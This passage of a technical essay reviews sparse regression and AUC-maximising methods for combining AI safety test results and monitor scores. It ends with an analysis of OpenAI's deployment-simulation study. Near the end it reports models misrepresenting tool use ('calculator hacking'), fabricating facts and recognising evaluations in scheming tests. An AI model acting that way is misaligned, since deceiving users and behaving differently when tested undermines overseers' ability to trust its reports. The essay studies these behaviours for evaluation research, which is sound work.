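Gui and Li (2005), in *Threshold Gradient Descent Method for Censored Data Regression with Applications in Pharmacogenomics*, made a similar choice in a study of survival after chemotherapy for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. They had 7,399 gene measurements on 240 patients, and fitted the scores on 160 patients and tested them on the other 80. The number of non-zero weights fell steeply as τ rose:

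| τ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 7,399 | 1,171 | 464 | 140 | 43 | 4 |

In cross-validation, thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 did about equally well, so 0.8 was preferred because it selected fewer genes. On the 80 test patients, τ = 1 with four genes predicted survival almost as accurately as τ = 0.8 with 43. Both had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.68 over the first ten years, and low thresholds did clearly worse.

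The two scores differ more in what researchers can learn from them about the disease. At τ = 0.8, the score contained seven measurements from one family of closely related immune genes, some of them repeat measurements of the same gene, while at τ = 1 it contained only one from that family. A researcher looking for every gene involved would want the longer list, as would an evaluator who worries that one of her tests will stop working, for instance because its questions leak into training data. An evaluator who only wants a prediction from few tests could use the four-measurement score.

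Both lists may contain useless signals. *Multi-TGDR* (Tian and Suárez-Fariñas, 2013) extended the method to outcomes with three or more categories and tested it on simulated data with 100 signals, of which four mattered. The extended method nearly always found those four, but it kept 28 signals on average. It kept 30 when each useful signal had a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 with a useless one. Cross-validation doesn't prevent this because small weights on useless signals do little harm to predictions.

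Bagging refits the score on many random resamples of the cases and keeps only the signals that a large enough share of the fits select. With a cutoff of 80% of the fits, the average number of signals fell from 28 to 5.4 and the error rate fell from 13.9% to 12.0%. A cutoff of 40% still left 21 signals, so the benefit depends heavily on the cutoff, which is another setting the analyst has to choose.

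### Comparisons with the lasso, elastic net and boosting

*Simulation Studies as Designed Experiments* (2014) lists three known problems with using the lasso on overlapping signals. It can't select more signals than there are cases, so an evaluator with 40 AI models would get at most 40 tests. It tends to take one signal from a correlated group and drop the rest. And when the signals are highly correlated, ridge regression often predicts better. The elastic net adds a ridge penalty, which addresses all three problems. It tends to keep or drop correlated signals together, but *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* (2026) points out that these groupings reflect how the signals vary together, not how they relate to the outcome. The 2026 paper also warns that the lasso and the elastic net can both make unstable selections.

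Allerbo and colleagues made the closest comparison between the elastic net and threshold gradient descent, using their own variant, elastic gradient descent. In simulations with 100 training cases and 50 to 200 signals, elastic gradient descent had prediction errors similar to the elastic net's. They also compared the methods on nine real datasets, four of which appear below. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a score predicts on new cases, and brackets show the number of non-zero weights.

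| Dataset | Cases × signals | Elastic gradient descent | Elastic net | Version with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of English texts | 2,834 × 768 | 0.69 (105) | 0.73 (304) | 0.58 (22) |
| Superconductors | 21,263 × 81 | 0.70 (81) | 0.72 (64) | 0.62 (15) |
| Protein structure | 45,730 × 9 | 0.24 (7) | 0.28 (9) | 0.15 (2) |
| Popularity of Twitter topics | 291,624 × 77 | 0.94 (60) | 0.94 (49) | 0.93 (8) |

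The elastic net was more accurate than elastic gradient descent on three of the nine datasets, equally accurate on five and very slightly less accurate on one. Elastic gradient descent was far faster, taking 1.7 seconds on the readability data compared with about 1,400 for the elastic net. The difference in speed would matter little for 40 AI models, because either method finishes quickly at that size.

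The version with τ = 1 had the lowest R² on all nine, but this is weak evidence against the lasso. In that version, each step changes a weight by a fixed 0.01, and fitting ends once such a step no longer reduces the error. It can therefore stop well before reaching the unrestricted fit, which is often close to the best fit when there are tens of thousands of cases and a few dozen signals.

Fan, Zhang and Ma (2022) compared threshold gradient descent with the lasso in *Survival Analysis with High-Dimensional Omics Data*. They used both methods to fit a Cox regression, the standard way to relate a weighted sum to survival times, and measured accuracy with the C-index. The C-index is roughly the share of pairs of patients whose order of death the score predicts correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

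| Data | Cases × signals | Threshold gradient descent | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000 × 1,000 | 0.919 | 0.718 |
| Ovarian cancer | 3,769 × 513 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Breast cancer | 1,093 × 63 | 0.652 | 0.671 |

The plain lasso was probably badly tuned in the simulation, so the wide gap in the results is hard to take at face value. The effects were linear and equally strong, and there were 1,000 cases, which should be easy conditions for a lasso. Yet if it found most of the useful signals, its selection score implies that only about one in forty of the signals it kept was useful. Fan and colleagues got a C-index of 0.91 when they used a lasso penalty in a small neural network on the same kind of data.

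The two methods performed almost equally on the real data. The gaps of 0.004 and 0.019 are smaller than the typical variation between random splits of the patients. On the ovarian data, threshold gradient descent selected 26 genes and the lasso selected 54, so threshold gradient descent may have an advantage when each signal is expensive. However, all eleven real datasets in these two studies have more cases than signals, while the evaluator has more signals than cases.

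In its simplest linear form, boosting repeatedly finds the signal that best predicts the current residuals and adds a small multiple of it to the score. With standardised signals, this is almost the same as threshold gradient descent with τ = 1, so the results should be similar. More common forms of boosting add small decision trees, which can capture interactions between signals, but the score is then no longer a weighted sum of the signals. Fan and colleagues write that threshold gradient descent has outperformed boosting in many settings, but they didn't test boosting in their own experiments. They did test a random forest, which is also based on trees, and it was less accurate than both linear methods on the two cancer datasets.

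### Newer sparse methods

Some researchers have looked for penalties that give sparser scores than the lasso, which can remove weak signals only by also shrinking strong ones. Non-convex penalties, such as the sum of the square roots of the absolute weights, shrink large weights less. *Cancer survival analysis using semi-supervised learning method* (2016) argues for this penalty on the grounds that lasso scores are not sparse enough for biology. But non-convex penalties can create several local minima, so the resulting score may depend on where the algorithm starts.

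Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, get a similar effect without that drawback. Their method, uniLasso, has two stages:

1. For each signal separately, predict every case's outcome with a one-signal regression fitted to the other cases.
2. Use these predictions as the signals in a lasso that allows only non-negative weights.

A signal's final weight is its slope from the one-signal regression times its weight from the second stage. It therefore has the same sign as the signal's own relation to the outcome, or is zero. For uncorrelated signals with unrestricted weight b, the two methods shrink the size of the weight to approximately:

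lasso: |b| − λ

uniLasso: |b| − λ/|b|

Each method sets a weight to zero if its result is negative. With λ = 0.2 for the lasso and 0.04 for uniLasso, both remove every weight below 0.2. But the lasso shrinks a weight of 0.6 to 0.40, while uniLasso shrinks it to 0.53.

In simulations with 300 cases and 1,000 signals, uniLasso kept 15 signals on average, with a mean squared error of 0.59, while the lasso kept 54, with an error of 0.55. uniLasso's selections also varied less across subsets of the data. Chatterjee and colleagues fitted both methods to 50 random subsets of a dataset on the prices of 205 cars. For a typical pair of subsets, more than 80% of the signals that uniLasso selected in either subset were selected in both, compared with 60% for the lasso.

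The restriction on signs can increase prediction error. In one of their simulations, two signals were positively correlated but needed weights of 1 and −0.5, and uniLasso's error was about twice the lasso's. The same could easily happen with AI tests. Suppose that harm in real use depends on how much more often an AI model refuses harmful requests than harmless ones. The score then has to subtract one refusal rate from the other, even if each rate on its own is associated with less harm. Threshold gradient descent can give the two tests weights with opposite signs, unless the analyst has ruled out negative weights.

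*Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues, 2026) compares uniLasso with the lasso on data covering 336,442 people and 1,080,968 genetic variants. It measures accuracy with R² for height and body mass index, and with AUC for two diseases.

| Outcome | Lasso accuracy | Lasso weights | uniLasso accuracy | uniLasso weights |
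|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.713 | 55,038 | 0.707 | 34,256 |
| Body mass index | 0.119 | 33,076 | 0.103 | 18,833 |
| Asthma | 0.619 | 5,556 | 0.620 | 3,030 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.758 | 2,615 | 0.757 | 1,009 |

Dropping about half of the variants barely reduced the predicted variation for three of the outcomes, but reduced it by 13% for body mass index. Only 27% to 36% of the variants that either method selected were on both methods' lists, depending on the outcome. When signals are correlated, very different lists can predict equally well, even with hundreds of thousands of cases. A test's absence from a fitted score is therefore poor evidence that the test is uninformative.

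### Why the lasso family became standard

When the lasso was introduced, the main alternatives were subset selection, which gave simple equations that predicted poorly, and ridge regression, which predicted well but kept every variable (*Comparing Bayesian Variable Selection to Lasso Approaches for Applications in Psychology*, 2023). The lasso shrinks coefficients and selects variables in one step. Threshold gradient descent does too, but it came eight years later, and Allerbo and colleagues still cite the 2004 paper as an unpublished manuscript.

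Software probably mattered as much. Fast lasso programs use coordinate descent, which updates one signal's weight at a time, using a simple formula for its best value given all the other weights. The solution for one λ is also a good starting point for the next. Friedman himself co-wrote glmnet, a widely used program that works this way and also fits the elastic net. Richland and colleagues report that a lasso fit with about 250,000 people and 710,000 variants took around two and a half hours on 64 processor cores.

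A penalised fit is also easier to reproduce. The lasso minimises a stated quantity, so two correct programs given the same data and λ should produce the same predictions. The result of threshold gradient descent also depends on the step size and the number of rounds, and the method has one more setting to tune than the lasso. *Feature Selection for Longitudinal Data by Using Sign Averages* (2019) avoids the extra tuning by fixing the threshold τ at 1, which makes the method approximately a lasso.

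## Fitting weights so that the score ranks cases correctly

Squared error measures how closely a score matches the size of each outcome, but often only the order matters. For example, a reviewer who can read 50 conversations a day wants the most harmful ones at the top of the list. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, and by 2005 medical researchers had adapted threshold gradient descent to maximise it.

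### Why the AUC has no usable gradient

Suppose two monitors have scored five conversations, and the composite score is S = x₁ + w·x₂ (the numbers are invented):

| Conversation | x₁ | x₂ | S at w = 0 | S at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B (harmful) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C (harmless) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D (harmless) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E (harmless) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

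The AUC is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful conversation has the higher score, with ties counting as half. At w = 0, five of the six pairs here are in the right order and only B is wrongly below C, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. At w = 1, all six are in the right order and the AUC is 1. A score unrelated to harm would have an AUC of 0.5 on average. As a rough guide for medical tests, *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics* rates an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 as fair and anything above 0.9 as excellent.

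As w rises from 0, the AUC doesn't change until w = 0.5, when B overtakes C and the AUC jumps to 1. It stays there until w = 3, when E overtakes A and the AUC drops back to 0.83. Between the jumps the AUC is flat, so its gradient is zero for every signal and threshold gradient descent would never leave its starting point.

In their 2005 paper *Regularized ROC method for disease classification and biomarker selection*, Ma and Huang got around this by replacing the step from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

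smoothed AUC = (1/n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1 / (1 + e^(−(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/h))

Here i runs over the n₁ positive cases, j runs over the n₀ negative ones, and h sets the width of the curve. A pair separated by a wide margin counts as almost 1 if it is in the right order and almost 0 if it is in the wrong order. In the example, with h = 1 and w = 0, the smoothed AUC is 0.73 and its gradient is 0.12, so the algorithm raises w. More than half of that gradient comes from B and C, the only pair in the wrong order. A and E, which are far apart in the right order, add little to it.

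A small h makes the smoothed AUC closer to the real one, but it also brings back the original problem. With h = 0.1, the gradient in the example falls to 0.0003.

Doubling all the weights doesn't change the order of the cases, so it doesn't change the AUC. But it doubles every difference inside the sigmoid, which has the same effect as halving h. An algorithm could therefore increase the smoothed AUC just by inflating the weights. To prevent this, the analyst fixes the weight of one signal, called the anchor, at 1 or −1. In the example, x₁ is the anchor. The anchor stays in the score at every threshold, even if it was a poor choice.

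### The binormal version

Ma, Song and Huang (2006), in *Regularized binormal ROC method in disease classification using microarray data*, avoid comparing pairs altogether. They assume that the scores of positive and negative cases each follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation. The AUC then has a formula with an ordinary gradient and no h to choose:

AUC = Φ( (m₁ − m₀) / √(v₁ + v₀) )

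where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the score among positive cases, m₀ and v₀ are the same for negative cases, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 1,000 genes and 100 patients, this version took a few seconds and the sigmoid version took minutes. It should also be steadier in small samples, where moving one or two cases can change the ordinary AUC a lot.

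Unlike logistic regression, neither version assumes a formula for the probability of harm. Both also work when the share of harmful cases in the sample differs from the share in real use, so an evaluator could collect 200 harmful and 200 harmless conversations even if only one real conversation in 10,000 is harmful.

Ma and colleagues applied the binormal version to gene activity in 40 tumours and 22 normal samples from the colon, after narrowing 2,000 genes down to 500. The threshold controlled the number of genes in the score much as it does with squared error:

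| τ | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes kept | 18 | 26 | 73 | 278 | 481 | 498 | 500 |
| Average cross-validated AUC | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

They considered the differences in AUC very small and chose τ = 1 because it gave a short list. A rise from 0.88 to 0.94 may be meaningful, though with 62 samples it could be due to chance.

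Their test on held-out data is more informative. They split the samples at random 1,000 times, chose the 500 genes and fitted the weights on two thirds of them, and measured accuracy on the rest. They did the same with 49 breast tumours, predicting whether each had active oestrogen receptors, and compared the results with those from the 2005 paper:

| Method | Colon: AUC | Colon: errors | Breast: AUC | Breast: errors |
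|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binormal version | 0.94 | 14% | 0.95 | 8% |
| Sigmoid version | 0.91 | 14% | 0.96 | 6% |
| Logistic regression with a lasso penalty | 0.88 | 8% | 0.92 | 12% |

Shuffling the outcomes lowered the binormal version's average AUC to 0.50, as it should. So the method can find real patterns even with roughly ten times as many signals as cases. Its advantage over the lasso is less certain, since the binormal version's AUC typically varied by 0.05 from one split to another. On the colon data, the lasso had the lowest AUC but also the fewest errors. This is possible because the error rate, unlike the AUC, depends on where the analyst puts the cutoff.

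These tumours differ strongly from the samples they were compared with, and a battery of AI tests may contain weaker signals. Ma and colleagues simulated 30 cases with 1,000 signals, ten of which had different averages in the two groups. When those averages differed by 1.5 standard deviations, the mean AUC on held-out cases was 0.88. When they differed by half a standard deviation, it was 0.63, and increasing the number of cases to 100 raised it only to 0.66.

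Without held-out cases, the estimated AUC can be far too high. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2007), in *On the analysis of glycomics mass spectrometry data*, used the sigmoid version to combine 1,228 blood markers from 40 women, 21 of whom had ovarian cancer. The AUC was 0.995, but they had picked the markers by comparing the same 40 women. In their simulations with a true AUC of 0.95 and ten cases in each group, the average estimate was 0.967 for 10 signals, 0.973 for 25 and 0.978 for 50.

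Ye and colleagues also argue that Ma and Huang misunderstood which setting regularises the fit. Ye and colleagues' version regularises with a ridge penalty and runs until the weights stop changing. Without early stopping, the threshold has less effect.

### Outcomes without a natural cutoff

The AUC needs a yes-or-no outcome, but the evaluator's table of 40 AI models has a rate of harmful replies. She could call every AI model above 3 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations "harmful", but a cutoff of 4 would give a different AUC and perhaps different weights. Wang and Chang (2011), in *Evaluating the diagnostic powers of variables and their linear combinations*, discuss the same problem in diabetes, where health organisations revise the cutoff for a blood measurement as knowledge advances. They propose averaging the AUC over all possible cutoffs:

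AUC_I = ∫ AUC(c) f(c) dc

AUC(c) is the ordinary AUC when every case with an outcome above c counts as positive, and f(c) is the weight on that cutoff.

Suppose four AI models give 2.9, 3.1, 4.0 and 5.6 harmful replies per 10,000, and a score ranks them correctly except that it swaps the middle two. The cutoff can go in three places, and the AUC is 1 at the lowest, 0.75 at the middle and 1 at the highest. With equal weights, the average AUC is 0.92.

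A simpler measure, which Wang and Chang use for comparison, is the share of all pairs that the score puts in the right order. Here it is 5/6, or 0.83. The averaged AUC is higher because a pair counts only at cutoffs that fall between its two outcomes, so pairs with very different outcomes count more often, and swapping two neighbours lowers the averaged AUC only slightly. This gap is typical, so the two measures are not interchangeable. In simulations with 100 cases and a correlation of 0.5 between score and outcome, the averaged AUC was about 0.74, while the score put only 67% of pairs in the right order. *cgAUC-package* (Chang, Chang and Chen, 2014) provides software for the simpler measure.

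The averaged AUC depends on the weighting f, though not on any single cutoff. Wang and Chang try a flat weight within one standard deviation of the mean, a normal curve, and a smoothed version of the observed distribution of outcomes. They recommend the smoothed distribution because it works best with extreme values. In one simulation, the signal had no overall tendency to rise or fall with the outcome, and the outcome followed a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. With 50 cases, the ordinary correlation coefficient had a median absolute value of 0.83, wrongly suggesting a strong relation, while the averaged AUC was typically within 0.06 of 0.5. An evaluator who knows that regulators care about a particular range of harm rates could instead put most of the weight on that range.

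Wang and Chang also prove that the least-squares weights maximise the averaged AUC, whatever f is, if the signals and the outcome jointly follow a normal distribution. In that case, an analyst with many signals can use existing methods for sparse regression instead of a special algorithm. Maximising the averaged AUC directly can improve on the least-squares weights only when the data are not jointly normal.

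### Wang and Chang's algorithm

For data that are not normal, they smooth the averaged AUC with a sigmoid and maximise it with a version of threshold gradient descent:

1. Compute the averaged AUC of each signal on its own, reversing signals that score below 0.5. The best one is the anchor. Set its weight to 1, or to −1 if it needed reversing, and all other weights to zero.
2. Compute the gradient dⱼ of the smoothed measure for each signal j.
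3. Keep the gradients that pass the threshold and set the others to zero. This gives a direction in which to change the weights.
4. Try different step sizes in that direction and take the one that increases the smoothed measure most. This is called a line search.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the measure stops improving.

The line search replaces the many tiny steps of the original algorithm, so fewer rounds are needed. But Wang and Chang run the algorithm until it converges, so they lose the protection against overfitting that Friedman and Popescu get by stopping early, at a point chosen by cross-validation. They also fix τ at 1 in their experiments instead of tuning it.

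The threshold rule in the paper can't be what their software does. As printed, it keeps signal j if

dⱼ > τ · max(d₁, …, dₚ)

where p is the number of signals. At τ = 1, a gradient would have to be larger than the largest gradient, so no signal would ever pass and the score would consist of the anchor alone. The rule also lacks absolute values, so a signal that deserves a negative weight could never get one at any threshold. Yet the published results at τ = 1 include several non-zero weights per score, some of them negative. The software presumably uses Friedman and Popescu's original rule, which compares absolute values and lets the largest gradient pass at τ = 1. Anyone who programs the method from the paper should do the same.

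### What the experiments show

Wang and Chang tested the algorithm on simulated data with 50 or 100 cases and 4, 10 or 20 signals. In every version, the outcome was the sum of two signals and a random error, so the other signals were useless. The table gives the averaged AUC over 100 simulated datasets, for the least-squares weights and for threshold gradient descent (TGD):

| Errors | Signals | Least squares, 50 cases | TGD, 50 cases | Least squares, 100 cases | TGD, 100 cases |
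|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Normal | 10 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Normal | 20 | 0.928 | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| Cauchy | 4 | 0.669 | 0.735 | 0.659 | 0.724 |
| Cauchy | 10 | 0.690 | 0.750 | 0.664 | 0.733 |
| Cauchy | 20 | 0.740 | 0.789 | 0.649 | 0.739 |

With normal errors and 50 cases, the least-squares result rises from 0.900 to 0.928 as the number of signals grows from 4 to 20. The extra signals are useless, so they can't have improved the scores. Wang and Chang don't describe splitting the data into training and test sets. If they measured accuracy on the cases they used to fit the weights, we would expect this rise.

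Their other measure, the share of pairs in the right order, allows an exact check. With normal errors, the best possible score correlates with the outcome at √(2/3), or 0.816. A standard formula for normal data then gives the share of pairs that this score puts in the right order:

1/2 + arcsin(0.816)/π = 0.804

No weighted sum can do better than this on new cases, but the reported averages are higher, ranging from 0.807 to 0.852 for least squares and from 0.809 to 0.820 for threshold gradient descent. The useful signals taken one at a time involve no fitting, and their reported values range from 0.689 to 0.703, very close to the true value of 0.696. So the excess comes from fitting, and it is smaller for threshold gradient descent.

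This result may be due to the algorithm stopping short of the maximum rather than to the threshold. With 20 signals and 50 cases, least squares averaged 0.928 on the measure that threshold gradient descent was supposed to maximise, while threshold gradient descent averaged only 0.897, so it evidently didn't find the maximum. The smoothing may have been too coarse, or the convergence rule may have ended the search early.

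With Cauchy errors and 50 cases, both methods' results rose as useless signals were added, by 0.071 for least squares and 0.054 for threshold gradient descent. Threshold gradient descent's lead is probably still real, because it was ahead by 0.724 to 0.659 even with 4 signals and 100 cases, which leave little room for overfitting. Least squares did no better there than either useful signal alone, because a few very large errors dominated the fit. Wang and Chang didn't compare their method with simpler protections against extreme values, such as the Huber loss or replacing each outcome with its rank.

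The largest real dataset covers 381 patients, with seven signals such as blood glucose, age and body mass index. The outcome is glycosylated haemoglobin, which reflects long-term blood sugar. Threshold gradient descent had an averaged AUC of 0.826 (estimated standard error 0.018) and least squares had 0.816 (0.017), compared with 0.779 for glucose alone. Because both methods used the same patients, the difference between them is more precise than the standard errors suggest, but the comparison still favours threshold gradient descent, which was fitted to maximise the averaged AUC. AUC can also drop on new cases. In a liver cancer example from *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations*, the AUC of a single marker was 0.814 in the fitted equation but averaged 0.775 on cases left out of the fitting, a drop about four times the difference between the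 two methods in the diabetes data.

The diabetes weights also provide little evidence of how well threshold gradient descent selects signals, since it gave all seven a non-zero weight. On a second dataset, of 97 prostate cancer patients, it had an averaged AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.892 for least squares.

Wang and Chang describe their algorithm as "applicable even when the number of variables is huge". This is plausible as a claim about computing time, because each round needs little computation even though it compares pairs of cases. But their experiments use at most 20 signals, and always have more cases than signals. The held-out results on tumours show that threshold gradient descent can rank cases well with far more signals than cases when the outcome is yes-or-no, but Wang and Chang offer no such evidence for continuous outcomes.

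### What the AUC ignores

A score with an AUC of 1 can still give misleading numbers. Squaring a set of positive scores, or adding 100 to all of them, doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same. A new AI model's score therefore shows where the model ranks, but not whether to expect 3 or 30 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. An evaluator who needs that rate has to *calibrate* the score, which means fitting a curve from scores to outcomes, preferably on cases that she didn't use to fit the weights.

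The AUC also gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that the score flags), although most of these rates are useless in monitoring. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A false-alarm rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms a day. Now compare two imaginary monitors:

- **Monitor P** ranks half of the harmful conversations above every harmless one, and scatters the other half at random among the harmless ones. Its AUC is 0.75.
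- **Monitor Q** ranks every harmful conversation above 90% of the harmless ones but below the other 10%. Its AUC is 0.90.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, P catches about half of the harmful conversations and Q catches none. An algorithm that maximises the AUC would still select Q.

The *partial AUC* is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, counting only the useful range of false-alarm rates, from zero to a chosen limit t. A perfect score has a partial AUC of t, and a useless one has t²/2. With t = 0.01, P has about 0.005 and Q has 0. Hsu, Chang and Hsueh (2014), in *Biomarker selection for medical diagnosis*, recommend this measure for screening whole populations, where most people are healthy and even a low false-alarm rate affects many of them. Because the partial AUC can have several local maxima, they start the search from several sets of weights. Their method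 assumes normally distributed data and suits a moderate number of signals. Komori and Eguchi (2010), in *A boosting method for maximizing the partial area under the ROC curve*, build the score from curves or small decision trees rather than restricting it to a weighted sum.

A narrow range of false-alarm rates leaves few cases to learn from. Among 1,000 harmless conversations, only the highest-scoring one falls within a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With 20 harmless AI models, the lowest false-alarm rate above zero is 5%. The partial AUC is therefore an option for scoring thousands of conversations, but hardly one for scoring AI models.

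When positive cases are rare, another choice is the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of positive cases caught. If a monitor catches 80 of the 100 harmful conversations at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct. Lixia Zhang's *Classification and Variable Selection by Maximizing the Area under the Curve* fits a weighted sum to maximise the area under this curve.

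None of these areas tells the evaluator where to set the alarm. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Biomarkers selection and combination based on the weighted Youden index*, fit the weights and the cutoff c together by maximising

J = 2[π · sensitivity(c) + (1 − π) · specificity(c)] − 1

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases above the cutoff, specificity is the share of negative cases at or below it, and π sets their relative importance. Like the AUC, this measure changes in jumps, so the method smooths it with a normal curve, then adds a non-convex penalty to make the score sparse.

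They compared the method with logistic regression under a lasso penalty, using simulated data with 500 signals, of which ten mattered, and between 200 and 600 cases. Their method had a higher J in every setting and was better at picking out the ten signals. But they had generated those outcomes with a complicated formula that logistic regression can't represent. When logistic regression correctly described the data, the two methods had about the same J. They also chose the strength of the penalty using an extra simulated dataset, which an evaluator with 40 AI models wouldn't have. They did not include threshold gradient descent in the comparison.

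The choice of π matters a lot in monitoring. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and missing a harmful one is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, minimising the expected loss requires a π of about 0.05, but Sun and colleagues tested only 0.5 and 0.6.

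## Which outcome the score should predict, and on what cases

The first premise is that somebody has measured a worthwhile outcome on enough cases. The outcome column could hold several things:

| Outcome | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate in real use | How often an AI model misbehaves with its actual users | Harms too rare to appear in a sample, and anything the grader fails to recognise |
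| Recorded incidents | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Unreported harm, and the number of people who used the AI model safely |
| Expert judgement | Whether a specialist considers a reply dangerous | The user's circumstances, unless the specialist knows them |
| Result on a later, harder test | Behaviour in situations that the test's designers chose | Behaviour when nobody is testing |

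### Deployment simulation

OpenAI has measured the outcome in the first row. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four AI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They wanted to know whether the company could predict misbehaviour rates before releasing an AI model. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

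1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an AI model already in use, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Let the new AI model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This is the predicted rate.
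5. After the release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new AI model and compare the rates.

They tracked 20 categories, including hate, sexual content, fabricated facts and lying about tools. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading. If it makes the same mistake in simulated and real conversations, both rates will be wrong and comparing them won't reveal the error.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and measured rates across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. But the correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates alone, it works out to about 0.88, and reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, would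 have given 0.87.

Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their method would beat this simple forecast, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. It did better when rates changed more, and was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which an AI model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

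For a composite score, the measured rates are more useful than the predictions, because the rates could serve as the outcome the score predicts. But they aren't fixed properties of an AI model. In the typical category, the rate varied more between weeks with the same model than between one model and the next. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this.

An evaluator also has to combine the 20 category rates into one outcome. Adding them up for GPT-5.4 gives about 1,440 cases per 100,000 replies. Fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty and lies about tools make up 72% of that total, while extremism makes up 0.3%. A score fitted to the total would mostly predict dishonesty, so an evaluator who cares about extremism would have to weight the categories by severity or fit separate scores.

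### How well OpenAI's existing tests predicted real use

The same study compares the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of conventional tests made up of real user messages that made earlier AI models misbehave. These tests cover nine of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues checked whether each test result moved in the same direction as the real rate from one release to the next. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the conventional tests got the direction right 54% of the time, and the simulation was right 92% of the time.

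These percentages come from only 13 comparisons, of which the tests got seven right and the simulation 12. Three of the tests' six errors concern extremism. Every AI model had a failure rate of zero on that test, so the test predicted no change and counted as wrong each time. Excluding extremism, the tests got seven of ten right and the simulation nine. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the tests got 16 right and the simulation 20. The tests therefore look mediocre but still useful.

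The researchers fitted a line for each category to get rates from the tests as well as directions. Each line related the logarithm of the test result to the logarithm of the real rate, which makes it a small composite score with one signal and three cases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2). GPT-5.4 then had no failures on the test for non-violent wrongdoing, and the line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4. The tests predicted better than the simulation for harassment, self-harm and violence, and worse in the other six categories. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers do not treat it as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the fit after seeing the outcomes.

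Predictions may be poor partly because AI models can recognise tests. When GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts, it classified 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a transcript afterwards doesn't prove that the AI model behaved differently at the time. But in tests for scheming and for exploiting loopholes, it mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

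This probably doesn't explain the misses with the Challenging Prompts, because those prompts come from real conversations. A more likely cause is that OpenAI selected messages that earlier AI models had handled badly. Such messages are a small and unusual part of what people ask, and a new model may improve on them without improving elsewhere.

### Incidents, experts and later tests

Recorded incidents have the advantage of being actual harm. But Bengio and colleagues write that although harms such as AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented, systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. Incident counts also grow with the number of users, so the most popular AI model could have the most incidents even if it were the safest per conversation.

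Expert judgement depends on what the expert knows about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three AI models and had a fourth model rate its safety on a scale from 1 to 7. The same advice scored 5 for a generic user but 3 for highly vulnerable users whose profiles professionals had written. The researchers used an AI judge partly because human specialists would have needed extensive training to rate such advice consistently. A human expert who sees only the reply would also lack the information in the user profiles.

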